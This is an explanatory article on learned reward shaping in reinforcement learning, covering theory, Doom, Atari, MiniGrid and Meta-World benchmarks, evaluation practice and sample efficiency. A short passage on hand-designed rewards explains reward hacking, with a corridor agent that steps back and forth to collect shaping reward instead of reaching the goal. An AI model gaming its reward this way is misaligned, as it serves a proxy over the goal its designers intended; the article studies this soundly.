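# Learned reward shaping in reinforcement learning: performance and failures on control and video game benchmarks

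## What reward shaping is, and what it means to learn it

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward that defines a task, called the task reward, is often too infrequent to learn from. A game may give a reward only for a win, and a simulated robot arm may receive one only when the block is in the box. Shaping adds a second reward along the way to speed up learning. Traditionally, a person writes this shaping reward by hand, choosing what to reward and by how much. In learned reward shaping, an algorithm or a trained model makes some or all of those choices. Researchers usually test it on simulated control tasks and video games, because these take few resources to run and provide a score for comparing hand-designed and learned rewards.

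### States, actions and returns

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent observes a state s (such as the angle of a pole or the pixels of a game screen), takes an action a, and receives a reward, a single number. The environment then moves to the next state, s′. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run from start to finish.

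The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards from the present step on, in which later rewards count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, usually close to 1. The value function V(s) is the average return a policy collects from state s onwards, and the action value Q(s, a) is the average return when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

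Four learning algorithms recur in the experiments. Q-learning keeps an estimate of each action value. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. DQN does this with a neural network. A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy and a value estimate together, and makes an action more likely when it turned out better than the estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is similar but limits how far one update can shift the policy. SAC (soft actor-critic) learns from stored experience and adds a term that keeps the policy somewhat random. People use it mostly for continuous actions, such as motor torques.

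### A corridor with eleven cells

A simple example is a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 10. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right on each step, except that a step left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Reaching cell 10 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and all other steps earn 0. The optimal policy is to always step right, which reaches cell 10 in ten steps. With γ = 0.9, its return from cell 0 is 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, and the value of the cells rises from there to 1 in cell 9.

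An untrained agent moves more or less at random and needs 110 steps on average to reach cell 10 for the first time. Until then, every return is zero whichever way it steps. A task reward like this, zero at almost every step, is called sparse, while a dense reward is informative at most steps. Rewards can be much sparser than in this eleven-cell example. *TD or not TD* (2018) includes a scenario in the 1993 first-person shooter Doom where random exploration leads the agent to a health kit only once in 6,440 steps.

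A designer who knows where the goal lies can help by paying for progress:

F(s, s′) = 0.1 × (s′ − s)

With shaping, a step right earns 0.1, a step left earns −0.1, and bumping into the wall at cell 0 earns nothing. The agent trains on the shaped reward, which is the sum of the task reward and the shaping reward, so the last step into cell 10 earns 1.1. The agent now gets a signal from its first step. The Doom scenario Deadly Corridor, described in the Farama Foundation's *Default scenarios/environments*, uses similar shaping. The agent earns reward for getting closer to a vest, loses the same amount for getting further away, and loses 100 for dying. For a harder test, *Automated Curriculum Learning by Rewarding Temporally Rare Events* (2018) dropped the distance term and kept only 100 for the vest and −100 for death.

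The shaping reward is used only in training. *ViZDoom* (Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2016), which turned Doom into a research platform, includes an example set in a maze whose acid floor drains the agent's health. The task reward was 1 point for each tick of the game clock survived and −100 for dying. Training added 100 points for picking up a medkit and −100 for picking up a vial of poison, but neither counted toward the final score.

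### What an algorithm can learn, and from what

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the shaping reward as a function with adjustable parameters θ, which an update rule U revises as information I comes in:

θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, Iₖ₊₁)

The index k counts the revisions. Methods differ in what θ consists of and where the information comes from. Bahrpeyma uses "dynamic" only for shaping that changes after training has begun. Learned shaping is broader because it includes rewards that a model produces before training and that then stay fixed. A shaping reward doesn't count as learned just because it varies from state to state. The corridor's F gives different amounts for different steps, but it follows a rule that never changes.

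In the simplest case, the designer supplies the shaping reward F and the algorithm learns only a weight w that multiplies it. In the corridor, w = 0 switches the shaping off and w = −1 makes it push the agent away from the goal. *Sample Factory* (2020), a system for training Doom agents at high speed, adjusted the weights of several hand-chosen rewards in this way. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) lets the weight differ between states, so that the algorithm can keep a shaping reward where it helps and suppress it where it harms.

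An algorithm can also learn a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number for how promising it is. In the corridor, Φ consists of eleven numbers. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged even when the numbers are wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) learns a potential function and keeps improving it throughout training.

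Learning the whole shaping reward, one number for each state and action, allows more freedom. This takes twenty numbers in the corridor and a neural network in anything larger. In *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021), a second agent, the Shaper, gives the first agent the extra reward. One of its tests is a maze with two equally distant goals, worth 0.5 and 1, where the Shaper has to steer the first agent away from the lesser goal. The last option is reward code, a short program that a language model writes. Such a program can contain almost anything. For instance, the generated rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) include penalties for stagnation.

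As for the information, Bahrpeyma distinguishes nine sources, among them symbolic plans and other learning agents. For control tasks and games they reduce fairly well to four:

- The task score. *Sample Factory* bred a population of agents and kept the reward weights of those with more kills or wins. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) did something similar in simulated football, where the penalty for conceding a goal drifted towards zero early in training.
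- The agent's own experience. An algorithm can count visits and pay more for rare events, so that the first arrival in cell 7 earns a bonus and the hundredth next to nothing.
- Demonstrations or preferences: a recording of someone walking to cell 10, or a person's verdict on which of two episodes went better.
- A pretrained model, such as a vision-language model that ranks pictures of the corridor by how near the agent is to the end.

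The two choices are largely independent, and a potential function can come from any of the four sources. Of these, only the task score is also the measure people use to judge the agent. If a shaping reward lowers the score, a method that learns from the score therefore gets a signal to change that reward. A method that learns from the other sources relies on an assumption about what should help, and it may not detect when that assumption is wrong.

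### Shaping and its neighbours

Several techniques resemble learned shaping and use the same terms. Bahrpeyma classifies methods by what they do to the task reward R, and presents the classes as his own rather than as established terms. In shaping, the agent receives R + F. In reward replacement, a learned reward replaces R. Other methods redistribute R. After a successful ten-step walk down the corridor, such a method could credit 0.1 to each step instead of 1 to the last. The total is still 1, whereas the hand-designed F raises the undiscounted total to 2. Some methods leave the reward alone and change another part of the learning system.

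*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) describes a method between shaping and replacement. Agents that trained only on winning, drawing or losing learned nothing. Each agent instead trained on an internal reward, which a learned transformation produced from the game's points. Strictly, this is replacement, since the agent's reward no longer contains the match outcome as a separate term. But a population-based search tuned the transformation to raise the probability of winning, so the task reward still guided training through the search. It seems fair to group the method with the weight-learning ones, although the agent itself never trained on the outcome directly.

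Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, usually to recover an objective that nobody has written down. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because it makes every policy optimal. From a recording of ten steps right, an algorithm might infer a reward for standing in cell 10, or one for moving right. Whether this counts as reward shaping depends on how the inferred reward is used. If the agent trains on it alone, it replaces the original reward. If a researcher adds it to the 1 at the end of the corridor, it is shaping learned from demonstrations.

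Auxiliary losses are extra training targets for the agent's neural network, such as predicting its future health. They change what the network represents but leave the reward unchanged. The Doom bot Arnold, a runner-up in both tracks of the 2016 contest reported in *ViZDoom Competitions* (2018), used both reward shaping and an auxiliary loss. Its aiming network was rewarded for kills and pick-ups and penalized for losing health or ammunition, which is hand-designed shaping. The same network was also trained to classify whether an enemy was on the screen, which is an auxiliary loss. The competition report says the best bots handled sparse rewards through "auxiliary signals", which could refer to either technique, and Arnold's placing doesn't show which one contributed to its success.

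The distinction between shaping and replacement matters most for safety. Shaping changes the reward from R to R + F and leaves the rest of the problem the same, so harm can be defined as a change in the optimal policies. The potential form of shaping preserves those policies. Other forms may not, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* acknowledges this about its own generated rewards. Even a milestone bonus given only once can change which of two episodes ranks higher, and a bonus given on every step can favour the longer episode over the one that finishes.

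When a learned reward replaces R, the agent never receives R. Bahrpeyma treats policy invariance as undefined in this case unless an explicit construction ties the substitute to the original task. The result must therefore be judged by something outside the training, which can be the intended task criterion, a separate evaluator or human judgement. This is easy on a benchmark, where experimenters can withhold the game score during training and check it afterwards, but the agent can't learn from a score it never receives. If the learned reward is zero everywhere, an agent that trains on R + F will still eventually reach cell 10 by chance and learn from the reward of 1 there, while an agent that trains on the learned reward alone has nothing to learn from.

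### Why anyone would hand the job to an algorithm

Designers mostly find shaping rewards by trial and error. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024) call repeated testing of the reward essential in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*. Designers seem to have little alternative, because small choices have large effects. Suppose the designer of the corridor rewards each step right but forgets to penalize steps left. If the reward per step is 0.1, the agent in cell 9 does best to finish, for a return of 1.1. If it is 0.3, finishing returns 1.3, but stepping back and forth between cells 8 and 9 forever returns 1.42. This is a small example of reward hacking, in which the agent raises its reward without meeting the real goal.

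The medkit in Doom shows how little basis designers have for choosing the size of a shaping reward. *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives sound reasons for rewarding pick-ups, since nearly all the stored experience has a reward of zero when only kills are rewarded, but those reasons don't determine how large the reward should be. Kempka and colleagues chose 100 for a medkit, equal to the reward for surviving 100 ticks, and reported no run with another value. *Optimal Use of Experience in First Person Shooter Environments* (2019) also used 100, but added it to the change in the agent's health, which is measured in different units from survival time. In other work, collecting medkits is the task itself. *TD or not TD* gives a reward of 1 for a medkit, and *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, gives 6, compared with 3 for a stimpack and 1 for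 a vial. Those values can't be mistaken because they define the goal, whereas a shaping reward is a guess about what will help with a goal that already exists.

The worth of a medkit is hard to calculate in advance because it is the difference the kit makes to the value function, which the agent is still learning. In the basic scenario of *TD or not TD*, a medkit restores 20 units of health and the agent loses 6 units every 8 steps, so a medkit adds about 27 steps of life. It adds less when the agent's health is near its limit or other medkits are within easy reach.

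Even a parameter value that works in one setting may do little in another. *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* (2023) doubled the slope of its hand-designed shaping rewards. The defending agent then needed about 400,000 training steps instead of 550,000 against one type of attacker, but only 5,000 to 10,000 fewer steps against another.

Learned shaping is meant to replace manual reward shaping, and the 2018 paper on multiplayer agents described its method as "removing the need for manual reward shaping". That claim is a little strong. In *Sample Factory*, people still chose which events to reward, and the algorithm only adjusted the weights. In *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, the Shaper creates its reward from scratch, but people still tuned the coefficient on that reward over values from 1 to 50.

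## The benchmarks and how shaping methods are scored on them

Researchers compare shaping methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a simulator and a score. The most important property of a benchmark for shaping is how sparse its task reward is, because an extra reward helps little when the task reward is already dense. It also matters whether the developers supply a hand-designed dense reward and how carefully they tuned it, because a learned reward beats a two-term formula more easily than a formula that experts revised until the agent succeeded.

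| Benchmark | Task reward | Dense reward supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Arcade Learning Environment | Change in game score | None |
| NetHack Learning Environment | Usually the change in game score | None |
| Crafter, Craftax | First unlocking of each achievement, plus small amounts for health | None |
| MiniGrid | Up to 1 for finishing, otherwise 0 | None |
| MuJoCo locomotion | Speed minus effort, sometimes plus a bonus for staying up | The task reward is already dense |
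| Fetch | −1 per step until the goal, then 0 | Negative distance to the goal |
| Meta-World | Success or failure | Yes, in two versions |
| ManiSkill | Success or failure | Yes, from the developers |
| Isaac Gym | Varies, e.g. walking speed | Yes, from the developers |

### Games and grid worlds

The Arcade Learning Environment (2013) runs games for the Atari 2600 console. Its task reward is the game score, which the games' makers designed for human players. In Breakout, even random play scores some points by hitting bricks. Researchers call Montezuma's Revenge a hard-exploration game because the agent has to climb down ladders, swing across on a rope, jump over a skull and climb up to a key before it earns its first 100 points. It loses a life for most mistakes on the way. By default, version 5 repeats the agent's previous action with a probability of 0.25, so that an agent can't succeed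 by memorising one sequence of moves. Many older scores come from settings without this rule.

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game in which the player tries to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and escape with it, which takes tens of thousands of turns. The usual task reward is the game score, which rises fairly often, but an agent can raise it by killing easy monsters near the entrance. The score is therefore a proxy for the player's goal even before any shaping is added.

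Crafter (2021) is a small survival game modelled on Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time in an episode that it unlocks each of 22 achievements, from collecting wood to finding a diamond. It also receives 0.1 for each health point it regains and -0.1 for each one it loses. Many of the easy achievements are steps towards harder ones, so the task reward already encourages intermediate progress. Craftax (2024) is a rewrite that runs on graphics processors and includes a larger version of the game.

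MiniGrid's worlds consist of rooms, doors, keys and boxes, and the agent sees only the 7 by 7 grid of cells in front of it. In DoorKey-8×8, it must pick up a key, open a door and walk to the goal, and it receives no reward until it gets there. Researchers who want a hand-designed baseline have to write their own. *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, for instance, uses hand-crafted rewards written by its own researchers, who also tuned the size of the bonuses.

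### Simulated robots

MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and its best-known tasks reward simulated bodies for moving forward. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner receives a reward equal to its forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. The one-legged Hopper also receives a bonus for each step on which it stays up. Version 5 of these tasks no longer gives that bonus on the step in which Hopper falls, so the standard reward differs slightly between versions.

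The Fetch tasks (2018) use a seven-jointed arm that has to reach a point, or push, slide or lift an object to one. The reward is −1 on every step until the gripper or object is within 5 cm of the target. People count these tasks as sparse because a constant −1 is as uninformative as a constant zero. The dense version of the reward is the negative distance to the target. In the pushing task, this is the object's distance, which doesn't change until the gripper touches the object, so the dense reward gives no guidance until then.

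ManiSkill is another set of manipulation tasks. Its dense rewards typically combine distance terms with bonuses for success, according to *RDA* (2026), which uses these rewards as its strong baseline and the success signal alone as its weak one. NVIDIA's Isaac Gym simulates thousands of copies of a task at once on a graphics processor. Its tasks range from walking to turning a cube in a robot hand, and their dense rewards are mostly weighted sums of hand-chosen terms. NVIDIA has since replaced it with Isaac Lab.

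Meta-World has 50 tasks for one robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses Meta-World's dense rewards as its hand-designed baseline. For Franka Kitchen, a different robot environment, the researchers wrote their own baseline, which adds the negative distance from gripper to handle to the negative distance from object to target. The paper calls both baselines "dense", although Meta-World's rewards are the product of a much longer tuning effort.

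### How Meta-World's dense reward changed

Meta-World's developers wrote its original dense rewards, V1, by adapting a single pick-and-place reward to the other tasks. For some tasks, optimising the V1 reward never gave a high success rate. They later overwrote V1 with V2, a set of 50 mostly separate functions. In the pick-and-place task, V1 starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step, while V2 runs from 0 to 10.

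The change affected published comparisons. In 2024 the paper that introduced MOORE, a method for learning many tasks at once, reported a success rate of 88.7% on a set of ten tasks, against 71.8% for an older method called soft modularization. But MOORE had trained on V2, and the older method's figure came from V1. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, reran both methods on both rewards:

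| Method | Success on V1 | Success on V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft modularization | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 61.4% | 83.2% |

On V2 the 17-point lead disappears, and on V1 the older method is ahead by 10 points. The earlier results were therefore not comparable, at least on the ten-task set. The comparison on all 50 tasks is less clear, because the paper reports MOORE's V2 result as 65.3% in one table and 72.0% in another, against 65.8% for soft modularization. The effect also depends on the learning algorithm, since MAML, which learns to adapt quickly to new tasks, did about equally well on V1 and V2.

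*Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) had already attributed the difference between its baseline results and the original Meta-World results to the rewritten rewards.

McLean and colleagues' experiment also tests shaping, though they weren't studying it. The tasks and the success measure stayed the same while the hand-designed reward changed, and PaCo's success rate nearly tripled. A claim that a learned reward beats the Meta-World dense reward therefore means little without the reward's version. The 2025 release lets users choose either version. The "v3" in its task names refers to the software, and there is no third set of rewards.

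V2 is also a hard baseline to beat, because its developers in effect did by hand what some learned shaping methods automate. They kept adding terms to a task's reward until PPO learned the task. With these rewards, PPO reached roughly 90% success within 20 million steps on at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

### Sparse tasks made from dense ones

Researchers often test shaping on MuJoCo's locomotion tasks, after first making their dense reward sparse. In a delayed-reward variant, the simulator withholds the reward for, for example, 20 steps and then gives the total at once. Other variants replace the dense reward with one given only for success or for passing a certain distance. Meta-World's manipulation tasks can also be made sparse by training on their success signal alone.

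These artificial tasks are useful because the experimenter knows exactly what information is missing. They can train the same learner on the dense reward, the sparse reward, and the sparse reward with shaping, then measure how much of the lost performance the shaping recovers.

Benchmarks that are made sparse artificially may not show how a method would do on a task that was sparse to begin with. Bahrpeyma points out that the environment can keep a smooth structure that a learned potential exploits. In Delayed HalfCheetah, for example, a random agent still receives a reward every 20 steps, and the reward is larger when the agent has happened to move forward. The agent has to work out which actions earned the reward, but it doesn't have to search for one, as it would in Montezuma's Revenge. Sparse Meta-World is closer to a naturally sparse task, because a random agent may never succeed. Even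 there, the observation lists the coordinates of the gripper and the object, which makes a useful distance fairly easy to learn, while Atari pixels don't provide coordinates directly.

A delayed reward also depends on up to 20 earlier steps that the current observation doesn't show, so the agent can't predict it from the current state and action. A method that wins on such a task may simply cope better with missing history. With γ = 0.99, discounting also reduces a reward that arrives 19 steps late to 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.83 of its original value.

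### What the scores measure

The most common measure is the final task score, which is the average return or success rate under the task reward at the end of training. Papers define the end differently. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* averages over the last 100 training episodes, while *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) takes the last point of a smoothed curve. Smoothing helps because scores can fluctuate widely between checkpoints. In the latter paper, the score of a typical DQN run had a standard deviation of between 5.1 and 21.0 points over the last 20 checkpoints, depending on the variant and task, compared with at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. Reporting each run's best checkpoint instead would unfairly favor the less stable method.

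Success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task, also depends on how success is defined. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces the BIRD benchmark, counts a Meta-World episode as successful if the success signal is on for at least one of 500 steps, so an episode in which a robot pushes an object across the target and out the other side would count. On Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks such as feeding a patient, the paper instead measures the fraction of steps on which the tool is in place with suitable force.

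Two other measures capture learning speed. Steps to a threshold is the number of environment steps before the agent first reaches a chosen score. The area under the learning curve sums the score over training, and dividing it by the number of steps gives the average score. The choice of measure can change which method ranks first. Suppose in a run of a million steps, agent A jumps from 0 to 90% success after 200,000 steps and stays there, while agent B jumps from 0 to 100% after 500,000. A's average is 72% and B's is 50%. A reaches a threshold of 80% first, but it never reaches 95%, and B has the better final score. An extra shaping reward can easily produce an agent like A, which learns quickly and then stops short of the best policy.

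Atari games have very different point scales, so researchers convert each score to a human-normalised one:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

The 2015 paper on DQN reported 401.2 points in Breakout, where random play scored 1.7 and a professional games tester 31.8. DQN's normalised score is therefore (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) ≈ 13.27, or 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQN and random play both scored 0, against about 4,367 for the tester, so DQN's normalised score is 0% and its average over the two games is 664%. If shaping raised its Montezuma score to 400, a real breakthrough in exploration, that average would rise by less than 5 percentage points. Averages over many games are therefore a poor measure of performance in the games for which people most want shaping.

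Crafter's score is a kind of geometric mean of the success rates for its 22 achievements, so rare achievements count for more than they would in an ordinary average. With only two achievements, an agent that always unlocks one and never the other would score about 9%, while an agent that unlocks each half the time would score 50%.

A normalised score can also depend on which other methods are in the comparison. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* normalises MuJoCo scores by setting random play to 0 and the best method to 1, so adding a better method would lower the other methods' scores.

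More fundamentally, a benchmark score may not measure task success at all. For the same paper, two of its researchers watched clips of trained robots and rated how well each had completed its task. The rank correlation between their ratings and the benchmark score was 0.78 on Meta-World but only 0.26 on the walking and crawling tasks of HumanoidBench, where the score was the dense reward supplied with the benchmark. The study was small and the raters had worked on the paper, but such a large gap suggests that scores measure task success much more reliably on some benchmarks than on others.

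### Scoring, tuning and counting steps

A fair comparison scores every method on the task reward alone. If experimenters reported the shaped return, the corridor agent that steps back and forth forever would look better than the one that reaches the goal. A comparison can also be unfair when the score differs from the reward that ships with the environment. BIRD scores HalfCheetah by distance covered, but the shipped reward also penalizes effort. An agent trained on that reward should give up a little distance to save effort, so a learned reward that ignores effort has an advantage.

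Equal tuning is harder to arrange. Methods that keep changing the reward have extra settings, such as how often to update it, and Bahrpeyma asks for comparable tuning budgets for the new method and its baselines. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, the hand-crafted rewards had tuned bonuses, but the exploration bonus used an untuned coefficient of 0.1 in every environment. The researchers later searched over coefficients, but only for the two DoorKey tasks, so the main results may understate how well the exploration bonus can perform.

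The choice of learning algorithm can also hide differences between shaping methods. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses PPO at its default settings on Meta-World because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward. Still, only four of its ten Meta-World tasks left existing methods much room for improvement, so averaging over all ten dilutes any differences.

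Finding the reward also takes environment steps. A typical search in BIRD runs for five rounds, trains eight agents per round and gives each agent a million steps on most of the benchmarks. The total is 40 million steps, but a learning curve of the winning agent alone would show only one million. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* reports that its search uses up to three trial runs of 500 episodes each, on top of 3,000 episodes of full training. This is up to 50% more than the baselines received, and the paper also includes comparisons with matched budgets. *RDA* gives its sparse-reward baseline the same computational budget as its own method.

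But nobody counts the training steps that went into a hand-designed reward. Meta-World's developers must have trained PPO many times while they adjusted the 50 reward functions in V2, and later users don't have to repeat that work. For a new task that someone will train once, all the steps spent searching for a reward matter. If many people will reuse the reward, as they do with a benchmark's, the number of search steps per use becomes small for learned and hand-designed rewards alike.

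### Seeds and confidence intervals

Two training runs that differ only in their seed can end with very different scores, so an apparent improvement could be due to chance. Henderson and colleagues made this variation widely known in 2018. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts that they changed only the seed on MuJoCo tasks and obtained learning curves that didn't overlap.

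The standard remedy is to train with several seeds and report a confidence interval. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which calls a single-seed result an anecdote, gives the simplest form. For n seeds with mean score X̄ and standard deviation s, the 95% interval is

X̄ ± t × s/√n

where t is a factor from Student's t-distribution that shrinks as n grows. If the success rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between seeds, three seeds give an interval of ±50 points, five give ±25, ten give ±14 and fifty give ±6. A paper with three seeds per method can hardly show anything but an enormous effect.

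This formula works poorly when most runs succeed and a few fail completely, which is common on sparse-reward tasks. Many researchers prefer a bootstrap interval. They resample the seeds with replacement thousands of times, recompute the mean each time, and report the range of the middle 95% of those means.

Agarwal and colleagues applied such intervals in 2021 to Atari 100k, a test that allows only 100,000 steps per game. According to the economics survey, several well-known improvements vanished or reversed. They also proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of runs before averaging. This keeps a few lucky runs from deciding the result, but it can also hide failures caused by shaping. If an extra reward makes two runs in ten collapse on some task, the interquartile mean for that task leaves both out. Judging whether shaping is safe therefore requires looking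 at the worst runs as well.

Ten seeds is now a common choice. McLean and colleagues used ten and reported interquartile means. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) chose ten in *CRAX* after finding that the intervals on their safety benchmark shrank quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. Simulators that run on graphics processors make it faster to run this many seeds, and theirs trains up to 200 times faster than comparable ones on ordinary processors. Some papers still use fewer for some results. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* uses ten seeds for most of its main results but six for part of its locomotion results, and BIRD drops from ten to five on tasks that need more compute.

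*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* is much stricter, with fifty seeds per method. For each seed, every method starts from the same random state, and the paper compares the methods seed by seed. Even when all fifty runs succeed, its 95% interval for the chance that a new run succeeds extends down to 92.9%. By the same formula, the lower bound for ten successes out of ten would be about 72%.

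Experimenters testing learned rewards must also choose whether to train several agents on one learned reward or learn several rewards and train an agent on each. On DoorKey-8×8, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* reports a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points between generated rewards and 0.3 between training runs. Training ten agents on a single generated reward would therefore have produced a narrow interval but revealed almost nothing about the method. BIRD avoids this problem by running a complete new search for each seed.

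### A protocol for rewards that change during training

A reward that keeps changing needs more controls than a fixed one. If it beats the unshaped baseline, the benefit might come from what the reward contains, and the constant updating might add nothing. Bahrpeyma therefore proposes three comparisons: the unshaped agent, the best available fixed potential, and the new method with its updates switched off. He also asks for the following:

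- at least one test with a deliberately misleading signal, to see whether performance collapses
- results under the task reward throughout training, with the shaped return reported separately
- enough seeds, and their spread, to tell an improvement from chance
- separate treatment of naturally sparse and artificially sparse tasks
- an account of implementation details that could break a theoretical guarantee, such as how the agent reuses stored rewards.

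The comparison with switched-off updates seems the most valuable, because it is easy to run and tests the central claim directly. The best fixed potential is harder to find because it requires a search, and a poor search makes any changing reward look good by comparison. Bahrpeyma presents the protocol as a standard for future work and hasn't checked how many published experiments would meet it.

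He also looked for a benchmark suited to such tests but found none that combined naturally sparse rewards, control over the quality of prior knowledge, targets that shift over time, and long tasks made of several parts. Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack, for example, have long tasks with rare rewards, but neither lets an experimenter adjust the quality of the prior knowledge.

He last searched in August 2026. The closest candidate since then is BIRD, from October 2026, which puts 14 published methods for designing rewards by trial and error into one framework and compares six of them with the same learner, nearly all with the same training budget. It therefore compares rewards written by language models more fairly than earlier work did. However, it covers only robot control tasks that already have a dense reward, which it hides from the model that writes the new one. It also has no built-in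 control over the quality of prior knowledge.

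## Sample efficiency: why an extra reward can speed learning or slow it

The usual argument for shaping is that denser rewards improve sample efficiency, meaning that the agent needs fewer environment steps to reach a given task score. The argument depends on three assumptions: the agent rarely finds the task reward by chance, the shaping reward points towards the task reward, and the agent can follow that guidance. Shaping can greatly reduce the number of steps when all three hold, but if any one fails, it may have no effect, slow learning or prevent it.

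### What a blind search costs

The corridor shows how much there is to save. Let d(k) be the average number of steps a random walker takes to get from cell k to cell k + 1 for the first time. In cell 0, half its steps hit the wall, so d(0) = 2. In any later cell, it either moves on or falls back a cell and has to make up the lost ground:

d(k) = 1 + ½ × (d(k−1) + d(k)), which gives d(k) = d(k−1) + 2

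The ten crossings therefore take 2 + 4 + … + 20 = 110 steps, and a corridor with n crossings takes n(n + 1) steps. A corridor twice as long takes 420 steps, which is still a small number.

Now suppose that every wrong step returns the walker to cell 0, as death does in many games. The walker needs n correct steps in a row, which takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps on average, or 2,046 for n = 10. Doubling the length raises the average to about 2.1 million steps. So a distant reward isn't necessarily hard to find. Random exploration works fairly well when mistakes lose little progress, and it fails when they undo all of it.

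The shaping reward F = 0.1 × (s′ − s) removes the need to search in both corridors. An agent that considers only its immediate reward needs to try each action at most once per cell to find which one gives the higher reward. This takes at most 29 steps in the ordinary corridor and 65 in the one with resets.

Shaping also helps after the agent has found the goal. Plain Q-learning passes value back from state to state, so the first success changes only the estimate in cell 9. The agent can need ten successful walks to learn anything about cell 0. With shaping, every cell has its own signal from the start.

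### The reward horizon

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, made this intuition measurable by defining a reward horizon. A task has a reward horizon of H if looking H steps ahead is enough to identify the best next action in every state that the optimal policy can reach. The returns must also not be too noisy to compare within a reasonable time. The corridor has a reward horizon of 10 without shaping, because any shorter plan from cell 0 earns nothing, and a horizon of 1 with shaping.

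A proven bound exists for a simple algorithm that tries every H-step plan from each state it needs information about. The bound grows exponentially with H but doesn't depend on the total number of states. From cell 0, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans without shaping and two with it.

Their experiment used ordinary Q-learning, which the proof doesn't cover, on a simulated two-legged walker. Each episode lasted about 30 actions, and the aim was to walk as far as possible. They took a shaping function that already worked well and changed only how often the agent received it, paying out the average at the end of each interval. The agent's average distance first reached 11 metres after:

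- 1,400 episodes with shaping on every action
- 2,700 with shaping every 5 actions
- 4,500 with shaping every 15 actions
- 7,000 without shaping.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of shaping with no shaping, because the reward's content stayed the same and only its delay changed. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) reports the same pattern in a gridworld with random transitions. Neither result shows what happens when the shaping function is poor.

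To make learning easier, Littman and his co-authors (2022) recommend rewards that create a large action gap as well as a short horizon. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the others. In cell 0 of the corridor, stepping right is worth 0.387 and stepping left 0.349. The gap is only 0.039 because a wasted step just delays the goal. Shaping widens it to 0.104, so the agent can still pick the best action with larger errors in its value estimates.

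### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

Potential-based shaping, which for Q-learning works like better initial estimates, doesn't change the discount factor. Even with a perfect shaping reward, the learner therefore still tries to estimate the effects of its actions hundreds of steps ahead, although it no longer needs to look that far.

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, change the reward and the discount together. Their method, HuRL, starts from a heuristic h(s), a guess at the optimal value of each state, and trains the agent on

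r̃ = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′), with discount λγ

At λ = 0, the agent considers only the next step and relies on the heuristic h for everything after it. At λ = 1, h has no effect and the agent learns from the original task alone. HuRL raises λ during training, so the agent relies on h less and less. In the corridor with a perfect h and λ = 0, the agent in cell 7 receives 0.81 for stepping right and 0.66 for stepping left, so it can choose the right direction without looking further ahead.

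Cheng and colleagues proved that the agent's shortfall from the optimal return is the sum of two terms. The regret is what the agent loses by solving the modified task imperfectly, and a smaller λ makes it easier to reduce. The bias is what it loses because the modified task isn't the real one. If h is within ε of the true values everywhere, apart from a constant, the bias is at most

ε × (1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

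With γ = 0.99, this is about 35ε at λ = 0.95 and 10,000ε at λ = 0. These are worst cases, but they show why trusting a slightly wrong heuristic completely is risky.

A poor policy can still provide a good heuristic. In a ten-state chain where the best policy always moves right, a random policy's values made a good heuristic because they rose in the same direction as the true values. A short-sighted policy earned more from the starting state, but its values didn't rise in that direction, and at λ = 0.5 they led the agent to the wrong behaviour. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic improvable if, in every state, at least one action has a one-step lookahead value no lower than the heuristic's value for that state. The values of any real policy meet this condition, but invented values may be higher than the return any action can achieve.

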